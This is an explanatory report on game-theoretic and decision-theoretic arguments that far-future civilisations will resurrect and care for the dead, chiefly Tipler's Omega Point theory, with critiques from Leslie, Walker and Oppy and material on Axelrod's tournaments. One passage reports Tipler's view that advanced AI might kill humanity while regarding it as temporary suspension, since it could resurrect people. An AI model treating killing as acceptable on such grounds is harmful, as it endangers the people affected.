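# Game-theoretic arguments about the values of far-future and simulated civilisations

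## What the arguments claim and the ideas they rely on

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Decision theory studies how a single agent should choose when it is unsure of the facts. A few writers have used these theories to make predictions about the far future. The physicist Frank Tipler made the best-known case in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), arguing that beings at the end of the universe will resurrect the dead. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a more tentative possibility about civilisations that may themselves be simulated. Others have since written about bargains between civilisations that never meet.

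The arguments all concern whether reasoning about strategy can tell us what beings far more advanced than us will value, and whether they would bring back the dead. In this report, "successors" are these far-future intelligences, and "predecessors" are the earlier people, including us, whom they might help, ignore or harm. The method is appealing because it seems to require no knowledge of alien psychology. If any rational agent in a certain position would choose kindness, it doesn't matter what the agent is made of or how it came to exist.

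### Cooperation, care and resurrection

Hopes for a benevolent far future mix three claims: that successors will cooperate with one another, that they will care about beings who can do nothing for them, and that they will resurrect their predecessors. None of these entails the others. The members of a cartel can keep their promises to each other while overcharging everyone else. A civilisation might care a great deal about the weak beings around it and still not resurrect the dead, perhaps because it doubts that copying a dead person brings that person back.

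Future civilisations could also resurrect people without caring about them. The philosopher John Leslie, reviewing Tipler's book for the London Review of Books in 1995, found several possible motives in it. Engineers of the far future might need very exact knowledge of the past to steer a collapsing universe, might simply enjoy having that knowledge, or might want to make up for the miseries of our present lives. Only the last motive is kind, since a historian who recreated a plague village to study the plague, for example, would not be helping the villagers.

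Tipler grants that the resurrected could not "pay for or enforce" their immortality. He responds to this difficulty partly by observing that cooperation "is generally associated with altruism". His argument relies heavily on this step, which looks safer than it is because "altruism" has two meanings.

### Altruistic conduct and altruistic motive

Philosophers usually reserve the word "altruism" for acts intended to benefit another person for that person's sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* adopts this sense, but also records a broader one that covers any behaviour that benefits others, whatever the motive. A mother bear who risks her life for her cubs is an altruist in the broader sense, even if we don't know what she is thinking. Schefczyk and Peacock (2010), in *Altruism as a Thick Concept*, call the two definitions "psychological" and "behavioural", and judge the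 psychological one closer to ordinary speech.

Arguments about successors need the ideas of both altruistic conduct and altruistic motive, and must distinguish between them. A person's conduct is altruistic if they make some sacrifice to benefit someone else, whatever their motive. Their motive is altruistic if they value the other's welfare for its own sake.

A person can behave altruistically without an altruistic motive. A garage owner might repair a customer's car for free after the warranty has run out because she wants his business for the next twenty years. She would stop if he mentioned that he was moving abroad. The reverse is also possible. In the encyclopedia's example, a man too ill to use his theatre ticket rings the box office so that someone else can have the seat. He acts purely for another's sake but gives up nothing.

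The garage example is the worrying one for predecessors. The garage gives the customer free repairs because he can offer it future business, which dead predecessors can't do.

### Utility, equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The numbers can reflect anything the agent cares about, not only money or pleasure. For example, if an agent cares only about completing a catalogue of beetles, its utility function gives higher numbers to outcomes in which more beetles are catalogued. When an agent is unsure what an act will lead to, decision theorists calculate the act's expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

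Tipler defines an altruistic motive in terms of a person's utility function, using a definition from the economist Gary Becker. To have an altruistic motive towards B, person A must regard B's welfare as an ultimate end, and A's utility must rise purely because B's does.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, and the standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players, Row and Column, each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. In each cell below, Row's payoff comes first.

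| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row gets more by defecting in either case, so game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The same is true for Column, so both defect and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the only equilibrium, because a player who switches while the other still defects drops from 1 to 0, whereas in every other outcome at least one player would do better by switching.

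The reasoning that leads both players to defect in a prisoner's dilemma gives no reason to expect very intelligent players to avoid that outcome, because neither player has to work out what the other is thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), each player needs to know only his own payoffs. The players don't have to be selfish either. Two civilisations with entirely unselfish projects can end up in the same dilemma if each would rather see its own project succeed.

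Players can escape mutual defection if the game changes. Repeated dealings can change it, since a player who defects today may suffer for it tomorrow. Altruism can also change it, if it is strong enough. Suppose the numbers in the table measure material gain, and each player values the other's gain at some fraction *a* of their own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*a* and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better when *a* exceeds 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5*a* and defecting is worth 1 + *a*, so cooperating is better when *a* exceeds 1/4. Players who value each other's gains at more than two-thirds of their own will therefore cooperate whatever the other does.

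So a strong enough altruistic motive produces cooperation, but players with no such motive (*a* = 0) may also cooperate if they expect to meet again. An observer therefore could not tell from their conduct which kind of player they were.

### Simulations, emulations and hosts

The resurrection claim depends on computers that can reproduce people. In a 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom distinguished simulation from emulation. A simulation, such as a weather forecast, is a model that has only some of the original's properties. An emulation has all the relevant ones, including the internal workings that produce the behaviour. An example is a program that runs an old games console's software just as the console did.

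Tipler uses a stricter definition, in which an emulation is an "absolutely precise simulation". Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap uses a weaker standard for brains, because brains are noisy and very probably chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting state grow until two copies diverge. They require only that an emulation behave within the range expected of the original brain if it were exposed to the same noise.

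Resurrection by emulation means running an emulation of a dead person, on the assumption that the emulation is that person. Besides computing power, this requires that enough information about the dead survives, or that the successors can do without it. The emulation must also be conscious, and it must be the person who died rather than someone new with that person's memories. Tipler fully accepts that it would be the same person, because he counts a perfect emulation and its original as the same thing if nothing could ever distinguish them. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap treats personal identity as a separate level of success, beyond reproducing how one particular brain behaves, and does not examine it.

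None of this is close to happening. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) still divides the field into recording brain activity, mapping brain structure, and combining the two in a working, embodied model. When a newly released wiring diagram of a fly's nervous system led to a wave of online demonstrations, including one of a "fly" playing a video game, Mineault (2026) pointed out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody had uploaded a fly. Present limits hardly affect the arguments about successors, because those arguments concern the remote future.

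The host is the agent or civilisation that runs a simulation and controls what happens in it. As Bostrom describes it, a host could watch everything and suspend the simulated laws of physics. If any inhabitants noticed something odd, it could edit their brains or rewind a few seconds and run the scene again. A host might also be living in somebody else's simulation. Basement reality is the level, if there is one, that nobody is simulating.

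### Playing against one's own copy

Emulation makes it possible, in principle, for a person to play the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of themselves. The copy has the same memories and habits of thought, faces the same payoffs, and sits in another room with no connection to the original. The problem is whether the person should cooperate.

The answer depends on how an agent should account for its act when calculating expected utility. Under evidential decision theory, the agent considers what the act is evidence for. If I cooperate, that is excellent evidence that my copy is cooperating too. Let *q* be the probability that the copy does whatever I do. Cooperating then has an expected utility of 3*q*, and defecting has an expected utility of *q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 4*q*. Cooperating has the higher expected utility whenever *q* is greater than 5/7, about 71 per cent. With a perfect copy,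 *q* is 1, so cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1.

Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by its effects, and my act has no effect in the other room. Let *r* be the probability that the copy cooperates, which is the same whatever I do. Cooperating is worth 3*r* and defecting is worth 5*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 4*r*, so defecting is better by 1 + *r*, whatever the value of *r*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes cooperating here as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of a good outcome but does not help cause one.

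Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, took the causal side. He held that defecting is rational however alike the players are, and however sure they are of deciding alike, because each is better off defecting whatever the other does. He also showed that the two theories can differ even when the players aren't perfect copies. In his version, defecting earns a player a thousand dollars and cooperating gives the other player a million, so the theories differ on what to do once the players' choices match more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

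Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, argues that Lewis drew the wrong conclusion from his own case. Leslie imagines sitting opposite a computer replica of himself that matches his every gesture. He grants that he doesn't cause the replica to press its button, but he can ensure that it presses the same one he does, and he thinks that is as good as causing it for getting things done. In his view, the dominance argument fails because it treats the two choices as if they could vary separately.

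Philosophers have not settled whether a rational agent should judge an act only by what it causes, as causal decision theory holds. The question matters for bargains between civilisations that never meet, because neither party can affect the other. A causal decision theorist will therefore see no reason to keep their side of such a bargain.

### Possible, stable or to be expected

Conclusions about the far future also differ in strength, and people can easily prove a weak conclusion and then speak as if they had proved a strong one.

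The weakest claim these arguments make is that an outcome is possible. Bostrom makes a good case for this by estimating that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations a second, so the simulation would need at most about a millionth of the operations it performs in one second. This shows that successors could have the means to run such simulations, but not that they would want to, and one of the alternatives Bostrom leaves open is that hardly any advanced civilisation does. The small amount of computation required also has a downside, because a successor who could easily resurrect the dead into paradise could just as easily resurrect them into torment.

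A stronger conclusion is that an outcome is one equilibrium among many, but this doesn't establish that the outcome will be reached. The stag hunt, a close relative of the prisoner's dilemma, shows why. Two hunters who go after a stag together get 4 each. Either can hunt hare instead and be sure of 3, in which case a partner still waiting for the stag gets 0. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. A pair already hunting stag therefore has no reason to stop, but we can't conclude that a pair will ever start.

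The strongest conclusion is that we should expect a particular outcome. To support it, an argument has to explain why the players would reach that outcome and not another equilibrium. The reason could be a dominant strategy, a process that weeds out the alternatives, or independent knowledge of what the players want. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, for example, we can expect players who accept the dominance argument to defect.

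Anyone relying on cooperation, care or resurrection needs the strongest conclusion to hold. Tipler's claims are about that strong. He thinks we can "reasonably count on" being treated well, and that humans "probably will be resurrected". A weaker claim, that some successor somewhere will revive the dead, would require only one willing party with spare computers, but the same reasoning would also allow for one cruel party. Bostrom is more guarded. He suggests that even a civilisation in basement reality "may have a reason to behave ethically", but an agent with such a reason could still decide that its other reasons outweigh it.

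## Tipler's argument that beings at the end of the universe will resurrect the dead

Tipler first describes an end to the universe in which our successors have unlimited time and computing power. He then draws on game theory and economics to predict that they will use a little of that power to resurrect us. This prediction depends at several points on his account of how the universe will end.

### A collapse with room for infinite thought

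In *The Omega Point as Eschaton*, Tipler (1989) starts from the assumption that life can last for ever. He treats life as information processing and sets three conditions for this. Processing must continue along at least one path through spacetime to the end of time. The total amount of information processed within reach of that path must be infinite, and the amount stored must grow without limit. The last condition rules out endless repetition, because a computer with a finite memory would eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself.

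A universe that collapses in a finite time can still meet these conditions if thought speeds up fast enough. Suppose one second remains. If successors have one thought in the first half-second, another in the next quarter-second, another in the next eighth and so on, they will have infinitely many thoughts before the second is up.

Thinking takes energy, and storing each bit takes more of it as the universe heats up. Tipler proposes getting this energy from an uneven collapse of the universe. Radiation becomes hotter in the directions in which space shrinks faster, and the temperature difference can drive machinery. An uneven collapse can also remove event horizons, the boundaries beyond which no signal can ever reach a given observer. In most collapsing universes, horizons would eventually stop even the two sides of a brain from communicating. Successors would have to steer the collapse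 so that light could cross the whole universe, first in one direction and then in another, infinitely many times. They could do this only after spreading throughout the universe.

If no horizons remain, every path through spacetime ends at the same boundary point, which Tipler calls the Omega Point. He also uses the name for the collective mind that runs the universe shortly before the end and decides what happens to the dead.

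### The six premises

On page 227 Tipler separates the question of whether successors will resurrect us from the question of whether they will then let us live for ever. He answers the first on pages 225–227 and the second on pages 245–251. His premises are these:

1. Survival near the end will require more and more cooperation (p. 245).
2. Successors will be immortal or will expect resurrection themselves, and without horizons each can expect to deal with every other infinitely often, at least indirectly. They will therefore value the future highly (p. 246).
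3. In those conditions, individuals serve their own interests best by adopting "cheap" altruism, which means treating others well when it costs little (pp. 245–246).
4. Successors need total knowledge in order to survive, so historical research gives them a selfish reason to emulate the dead (pp. 227, 246).
5. The share of computing resources needed to resurrect humanity and preserve it for ever will become tiny (p. 245).
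6. Erasing the resurrected would not fit the best survival strategy (p. 246).

The fourth premise is meant to get us resurrected, and the others are meant to keep us alive afterwards.

For the third premise, Tipler relies on the political scientist Robert Axelrod, and on Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, who studied how cooperation can benefit players who meet repeatedly. He summarises their winning strategy as expecting good treatment from others, and treating someone as an enemy only if that person has just behaved like one. He credits Axelrod with the point that the most efficient way to follow this strategy is to be kind to everybody whenever kindness requires little enough sacrifice. Tipler uses this point to extend a successor's kindness from its partners to the dead.

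The fifth premise comes from Tipler's cosmology. He calculates that storage capacity grows roughly as 1/*t*, where *t* is the time left before the universe ends. If resurrecting humanity takes a fixed amount of storage, the share of capacity it uses shrinks in proportion to *t* and so approaches zero.

The resurrected can neither offer anything in return for immortality nor enforce it, so Tipler's argument depends entirely on these premises. He calls it "nonrigorous" on page 247, but claims a "completely rigorous" argument for the converse, that if successors grant us immortality, they will do so out of love. That argument uses Becker's definition of altruism, which Tipler equates with the selfless love of the New Testament. However, his own premises give successors selfish reasons to treat us well, so good treatment would not prove that they loved us.

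Tipler doesn't extend eternal life to everyone. Successors may leave an irretrievably evil person dead (p. 251). They will resurrect cockroaches and flies for the same reasons as humans, but will have no motive to keep them alive (pp. 249–250). Tipler thinks a human mind could, with enough memory, solve any solvable problem, whereas most animals are machines with a fixed range of states. Extra memory would lock them into repeating the same experiences, so eternal life would be "meaningless" for them. He allows that chimpanzees may qualify for eternal life, and that pets will be resurrected because their owners want them.

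The exclusion is hard to reconcile with the fifth premise, since keeping a fly alive would take fewer resources than keeping a person alive. It also depends on repetition being worthless. Leslie disputes this in his London Review of Books review, where he points out that a creature which truly returned to an earlier state could not be more bored the second time than the first, so if a pleasure was good once, its exact repetition is just as good.

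### What Tipler changed between versions

The 1989 article contains the passage about grace, cooperation and falling costs in almost the same words, but it doesn't mention Axelrod, Becker or infinitely repeated dealings. In it, Tipler writes "I cannot say" whether the Omega Point would choose to simulate the dead, although he adds that the drive for total knowledge would seem to require it. On page 219 of the book, he promises to argue that the Omega Point "will choose" to do so. The book's main addition to his account of successors' motives is the game theory and economics, so these have to justify most of his added confidence.

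He gave another reason in an interview with the science writer John Horgan, *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?* (2024). He said that anyone who kills a person and can resurrect them is "morally obligated to do so". He was explaining why he does not fear that advanced AI will exterminate humanity: such machines would know that they could bring us back, and would regard killing us as suspending our lives temporarily. This argument is moral rather than strategic, and it helps only if the machines care about their moral obligations. Easy resurrection could also become an excuse for killing.

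### Whether life could survive the collapse

Tipler's theory assumes that life survives to the end of time, as the Tulane mathematician Frank Birtel acknowledges in a friendly account, *Contributions of Tipler's Omega Point Theory* (1995). Tipler does offer a proof of this on pages 212–213. He holds that a universe without observers does not physically exist, and if life died out, nobody would be left to observe the universe. Only someone who already accepts this definition of existence has reason to accept the proof.

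The programmer John Walker objected to Tipler's use of this assumption to dismiss difficulties. In *Tipler's "Physics of Immortality" Rant / Review* (1994), he cited page 505, where Tipler considers whether quantum fluctuations would wipe out life near the end and answers that they cannot, because the universe must end with life in it. Walker replied that he could just as well adopt a rule on which Jesus returns at Easter 2001. He is right about the logic, because assuming that life survives is not evidence of whether a particular danger will kill it.

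One such danger is heat. In a 1994 review of the book in *Nature*, quoted in the philosopher Graham Oppy's *Colonising the Galaxies*, the cosmologist George Ellis objected that rising temperatures would break up molecules, then atoms, then atomic nuclei, leaving nothing in which to store complex information reliably. Tipler agrees that ordinary matter won't survive, and expects successors to compute with something else. Walker complains that Tipler never explains how they would build a computer out of free quarks and energy. Tipler has not narrowed this gap. He told Horgan that almost all the computation will take place when the universe is smaller than the Planck length (about 10⁻³⁵ metres), a scale at which nobody has tested a theory of physics.

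### The accelerating expansion

Recollapse was already in dispute when the book appeared, as the theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg acknowledged in an otherwise warm review, *Breaking a Taboo* (1995). In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), by the philosopher Clément Vidal, argues that this refutes the theory's core assumption. Tipler had predicted an acceleration but expected it during the collapse, which he told Horgan was "the worst mistake of my life".

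Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, concedes that his theory is false if the universe's expansion accelerates for ever, but argues that our descendants will stop the acceleration. On his account, the acceleration comes from a small imbalance in the energy of empty space, which exists because the universe contains more matter than antimatter. Stars turn only 0.7 per cent of the mass of their hydrogen into energy. Descendants who learned to annihilate matter could convert all of it, and the imbalance would shrink as they used up their fuel. The acceleration would then end and the universe would collapse.

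No known technology can do this, but Tipler predicts that somebody will invent one. The plan would also require matter to disappear everywhere, including in regions that our descendants can never reach, which he puts at more than about 10 billion light years away. He therefore infers that other intelligent species must exist, roughly one in each such region, and that they will burn their matter too. In 2024 he instead described the acceleration as something that life can control and that allows life "from a single source" to fill the universe.

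Tipler also argues that the known laws of physics require the universe to collapse. Under the quantum-mechanical principle of unitarity, the complete state of the universe at one time fixes its state at every other time, so information is never destroyed. If the universe expanded for ever, its black holes would evaporate completely, and Stephen Hawking had argued that this would destroy the information inside them. Tipler concludes that the universe must end before that happens. *The Ultimate Future of the Universe* adds that horizons would keep the entropy of a collapsing universe below a limit proportional to the square of its radius. The entropy would then fall to zero as the radius did, which would contradict the second law of thermodynamics. Tipler infers that the horizons must vanish, and that life must be there to remove them because it would be infinitely improbable for them all to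 vanish by chance.

The first step is the weakest. Tipler reports the astronomer Martin Rees's objection that many physicists reject Hawking's conclusion. If information escapes as a black hole evaporates, endless expansion does not violate any physical law. Tipler answers that rival accounts of how information escapes require new laws of physics, while his does not. That may be a reason to explore his account, but it is far from a proof that the universe will collapse.

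### What the recent dark-energy results change

Dark energy is whatever drives the acceleration. In the standard model of cosmology, its density is constant and the universe expands for ever. Measurements from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps the distances of galaxies, now suggest that the density may be falling. According to *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026), the evidence favours changing dark energy by 3.1 to 3.3 standard deviations after astronomers recalibrated the supernova data. This is below the five standard deviations that physicists usually require before they announce a discovery.

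A falling density of dark energy does not by itself imply a collapse. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fits one model to the data and finds a 93.8 per cent probability that the energy of empty space will settle at a negative value, which would eventually reverse the expansion. That figure depends on the model being right and on the range of values he allowed before looking at the data. In the version of the model that fits best, which falls in the remaining 6.2 per cent, the expansion does not reverse. The analysis gives no date for a contraction. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls a final collapse a "remote possibility". The expansion is still accelerating, as Lea (2026) reported in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*.

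So the new results weaken the case that Tipler's theory has been refuted, but they support only its prediction that the universe will collapse, which many other theories share. Tipler's theory also requires that the universe be finite and that life fill it and steer it so that no horizons form. Gialamas's calculations assume that space is flat, whereas Tipler needs it to curve round on itself like the surface of a sphere. If space were infinite, then by Tipler's account information about the past would scatter and never come back together.

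The results would also count against his explanation of the acceleration. He attributes it to a constant energy that will fade only when intelligent beings annihilate matter on a cosmic scale. If dark energy is already fading, something else is causing it to fade.

### Whether enough information about the dead survives

Tipler offers two ways of recovering the dead. In the first, successors reconstruct them from traces. Light that left a person a thousand years ago is still travelling, and in a universe without horizons the successors can eventually intercept all such light. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the complete state of the universe at any time contains enough information to work out its past.

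Even if information about the dead survives somewhere in the universe, later beings may not be able to read it. Walls and clouds absorb most of the light that leaves a person, and that light never showed the wiring of the brain. What a brain contained at death soon spreads among countless particles as heat and chemical change. In a note to the 1989 article, Tipler admits that he has ignored opacity and the scrambling of light, and that he cannot say how much information successors could extract. Oppy adds that anything lost behind the horizon of a black hole would be out of reach, an objection Tipler can answer only by insisting that no horizons exist.

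The first method also bears on why successors would resurrect the dead. Leslie explains in his London Review of Books review that engineers steering the collapse would need to know the past in detail, because they would have to exploit chaos, in which tiny causes have huge effects. Adrian Bowyer objected in a letter to the same paper that predicting a chaotic system takes infinitely precise information. This overstates the precision needed. In a typical chaotic system, a small error ε grows roughly as ε·e^(λ*t*), where λ measures how chaotic the system is, so a forecast with a tolerance of Δ lasts about (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε). Better measurements therefore make forecasts last longer, though each extra digit of precision adds only the same small amount of time.

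The better objection is that an engineer needs to know only the present state of a system. In a deterministic universe that state fixes everything that follows, so history would matter only as evidence about the present. A ship's pilot who knows the current, the wind and the position of the rocks gains nothing from the biographies of earlier pilots. Tipler compares the research to our own attempts to recreate the first living things, but biologists who do this want to know what kinds of organism could have formed, and they don't need to bring back each individual microbe to find out.

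Tipler's second method needs no information about particular people, because successors would emulate every possible human being, including the dead. The Bekenstein bound limits how many there could be. Under this bound, a sphere can hold at most about 3 × 10⁴³ bits per kilogram of mass per metre of radius. A person of under 100 kilograms fits inside a sphere one metre in radius, so 3 × 10⁴⁵ bits are enough to specify them completely, which allows about 10 to the power 10⁴⁵ possible states. If the surroundings must match as well, successors would have to emulate every possible visible universe. Tipler counts 10 to the power 10¹²³ of these.

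For comparison, Walker estimates that the universe at its largest would contain about 10⁹² particles. The method therefore would not work without the infinite computing power of the final collapse. Oppy doubts that even infinite computing power would be enough, because what a person is thinking about may depend partly on their surroundings and history. If it does, a list of possible brain states would not be a list of possible people.

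Another difficulty is that the second method removes the successors' reason for using it. If they emulated every possible human, they would learn nothing about which ones had lived. Similarly, a historian who wants to know how ten coins landed in 1800 could write out all 1,024 possible results, and her list would include the true one, but she would know no more than when she started. Under the fourth premise, the successors have a research motive only where traces of the dead survive, but Tipler introduced the second method for cases where no traces survive.

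### Whether the emulation would be the person who died

The philosopher Antony Flew argued that even if successors produced an exact emulation of a dead person, it would be a replica, and rewarding or punishing it for what the original did would be like punishing one identical twin for the acts of the other. Tipler answers on pages 227–239 that a person is a pattern, and that the same pattern is the same person whenever it occurs.

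Tipler's main support comes from quantum mechanics, in which two systems in the same quantum state are indistinguishable. This has measurable effects. Mixing a cubic metre each of two different gases at atmospheric pressure can yield enough energy to light a 40-watt bulb for an hour, while mixing two samples of the same gas yields none. He concludes that a future emulation in a person's quantum state would be that person.

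But two indistinguishable things are still two things. Two identical litres of oxygen, once mixed, contain twice as many molecules as one litre. In quantum mechanics, swapping two identical molecules makes no difference, but they still count as two. Walker makes the point by imagining a computer that runs a perfect simulation of him today. He doubts that his consciousness would be shared between his brain and the machine. If it would not be, he asks why waiting until he has been dead for 10³² years should help.

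Tipler also argues that an emulation would have enough continuity with the original. Our bodies constantly replace their material, so ordinary survival already means roughly preserving a pattern. This is his more persuasive argument, and it works best if successors reconstruct a person from traces the person left. He then extends it to the case where no such traces remain, saying that the fact that our biology used DNA would survive and provide enough continuity (p. 238). That can't be right, because this fact connects the emulation equally well to every human who ever lived or could have lived.

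Oppy rejects the whole approach. He holds that a computer emulation only represents a person, as a description does, and that nothing inside the computer is conscious. This will not persuade anyone who thinks that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, since an emulation would reproduce the organisation. His second argument does not depend on what computers can do. He argues that even a working robot duplicate of him would not be him if no causal or informational link connected it to his life, especially if many slightly different duplicates existed at once. This may still worry someone who accepts Tipler's pattern theory, because emulating every possible human would produce vast numbers of near-copies with equally good claims to be the same person.

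According to Tipler, Flew conceded at a 1990 colloquium that if successors would make exact emulations, it would be reasonable to extend the word "person" to cover them, and to care about one's own emulation as one cares about oneself tomorrow. The dispute would then be partly about what we have reason to care about, which physics cannot settle.

### The strategic premises without the Omega Point

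Someone who rejects the cosmology might still hope to keep the argument about motives. The premises depend on the cosmology to different degrees.

| Premise | What it takes from the cosmology | What is left without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Growing cooperation | A collapse that successors must steer together | Cooperation where some other shared need calls for it |
| 2. Endless dealings | Infinite time and no horizons | Long dealings between those who stay in contact |
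| 3. Cheap altruism | The conditions in premise 2 | A claim about any players who expect to keep meeting |
| 4. Historical research | The need for total knowledge in order to survive | Curiosity, where traces of the dead remain |
| 5. Vanishing cost | Computing power that grows without limit | A cost that may be small but never reaches zero |
| 6. No erasing | A best strategy for surviving the collapse | Whatever the remaining reasons for kindness support |

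The second premise is weakened most, because if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, distant civilisations will permanently lose contact with one another. Tipler argued in 1989 that even without acceleration, sending signals across an ever-expanding universe would eventually take too much energy. *The Beginning and the End* cites work by Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman that rules out eternal life in our universe. Successors may still interact with their neighbours for billions of years, which could be long enough for cooperation to benefit them.

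The argument depends less on its fifth premise than one might expect. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Tipler cites on pages 225–226, thought that our machine descendants would resurrect the dead before they had filled the galaxy. He and Tipler both believe that reproducing someone's essential personality would be enough, without matching the exact quantum state. If so, a civilisation with large but finite computers could bring people back, provided it knew enough about them. It would need a reason to do so, because it would have to give up something else, however small.

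## When repeated dealings make cooperation pay

Tipler thinks successors will have such a reason because they will keep dealing with one another. He relies on Axelrod's study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players meet repeatedly and each remembers what the other has done. Axelrod showed that even selfish players can have good reason to cooperate in this game. But that reason depends on what each player can do to the other in later rounds, and the resurrected can do nothing to the successors who run them.

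### How much the future has to matter

The discount factor, δ (delta), is the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. It combines patience with the chance of meeting again, so a perfectly patient player who thinks each round has a 10 per cent chance of being the last has a δ of 0.9. The round after next has weight δ², the one after that δ³, and so on. A payoff of *x* in every round is therefore worth *x* + *x*δ + *x*δ² + …, which adds up to *x*/(1 − δ).

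Suppose Column plays tit for tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying Row's previous move. The payoffs are still 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for defecting against a cooperator, who gets 0. If Row always cooperates, Row gets 3 every round, worth 3/(1 − δ). If Row always defects, Row gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

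Row can also defect, cooperate for a round while Column punishes the defection, and then defect again once Column has returned to cooperating. Repeating this gives Row payoffs of 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1 − δ²). Cooperating every round is at least as good when 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3.

Axelrod (1984) explains in *The Evolution of Cooperation* that when the other player uses tit for tat, only two alternatives to cooperating need to be checked, permanent defection and alternating between defection and cooperation. Tit for tat depends only on the previous round, so the best response to it must be a pattern that repeats within two rounds. If neither alternative does better than cooperating, no other strategy does, and two players who both use tit for tat are in equilibrium.

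| Value of δ | Row always cooperates | Row always defects | Row alternates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 26.3 |

These thresholds explain why Tipler wants successors to meet infinitely often. If players know which round will be the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An endless series of meetings has no last round, but it doesn't guarantee a high δ. A participant in the online discussion *Game Theory of the Immortals* points out that a player who discounts the future can meet someone infinitely often and still gain only a limited amount from all those meetings. For example, a successor who values each year at 99.9 per cent of the year before, and meets a partner once every thousand years, has a δ of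 only about 0.37 with that partner.

### Axelrod's tournaments

The thresholds determine when tit for tat is stable once both players have adopted it. To find out how it would do against a mixture of strategies, Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to two tournaments. Every program played every other, a copy of itself, and a program that chose its moves at random.

| | First tournament | Second tournament |
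|---|---|---|
| Entries | 14 | 62, from six countries |
| Entrants | Academics from five disciplines | Mostly computer hobbyists, with some academics |
| Length of a game | Exactly 200 rounds | Unknown to the players; 151 rounds on average |
| Winner | Tit for tat | Tit for tat |
| Top programs that were never first to defect | All of the top 8 | 14 of the top 15 |

The psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted tit for tat to both tournaments, and it was the simplest program in each. In the first, it averaged 504 points a game, where constant mutual cooperation would have earned each player 600 and constant mutual defection 200. The programs that were never first to defect averaged between 472 and 504, while the best of the others averaged only 401. The game between tit for tat and one of those others, JOSS, shows how defecting first could lower a program's score. JOSS played tit for tat but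 defected at random after a tenth of its opponent's cooperative moves. Two of these defections set off a run of retaliation, and from round 26 both programs defected every time. Both scored poorly, JOSS with 241 points and tit for tat with 236.

Programs that were too forgiving did badly in the second tournament. Tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament, but it came 24th when the biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second. Other programs tested their opponents with a defection and exploited any that let it pass. Axelrod concluded that a program must be ready to retaliate as well as to forgive. He described the setting as "an environment of mutual power", and his model assumes that no player can eliminate the other or leave the game. Tipler extends Axelrod's advice to kindness towards everybody when it requires little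 sacrifice, but the tournaments did not test how to treat someone who can't retaliate.

Axelrod also simulated what would happen if successful programs became more common over time. Tit for tat stayed in the lead for a thousand generations. A program called HARRINGTON spread for about two hundred generations by exploiting weaker programs, then died out because it ran out of victims. This gives a host little selfish reason to leave weak emulations alone, because it could replace its victims by running the same emulations again.

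Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original programs and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the repeats. A more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen, which stops cooperating with opponents that seem random or hostile, won 31 per cent. The original field suited tit for tat because the programs in it cooperated on 75 per cent of moves. When the researchers reversed 1 per cent of moves at random, tit for tat lost its lead. In another tournament they ran, with 272 strategies, machine-trained programs took most of the top places. These programs cooperated with one another but appeared to exploit weaker opponents, roughly as successors would if they cooperated among themselves and mistreated the people they had resurrected.

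### Why patience permits cooperation without selecting it

Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, however patient the players are, because nobody gains by cooperating alone with someone who will always defect. Axelrod showed that a small group can still start cooperation. If δ is 0.9, a permanent defector gets 10 points from a long relationship with another defector. A player using tit for tat gets 9 from a defector and 30 from another tit-for-tat player, so it does better than the defectors if more than 1 in 21 of its relationships are with other tit-for-tat players. This makes cooperation more likely to emerge, but many other arrangements are also stable.

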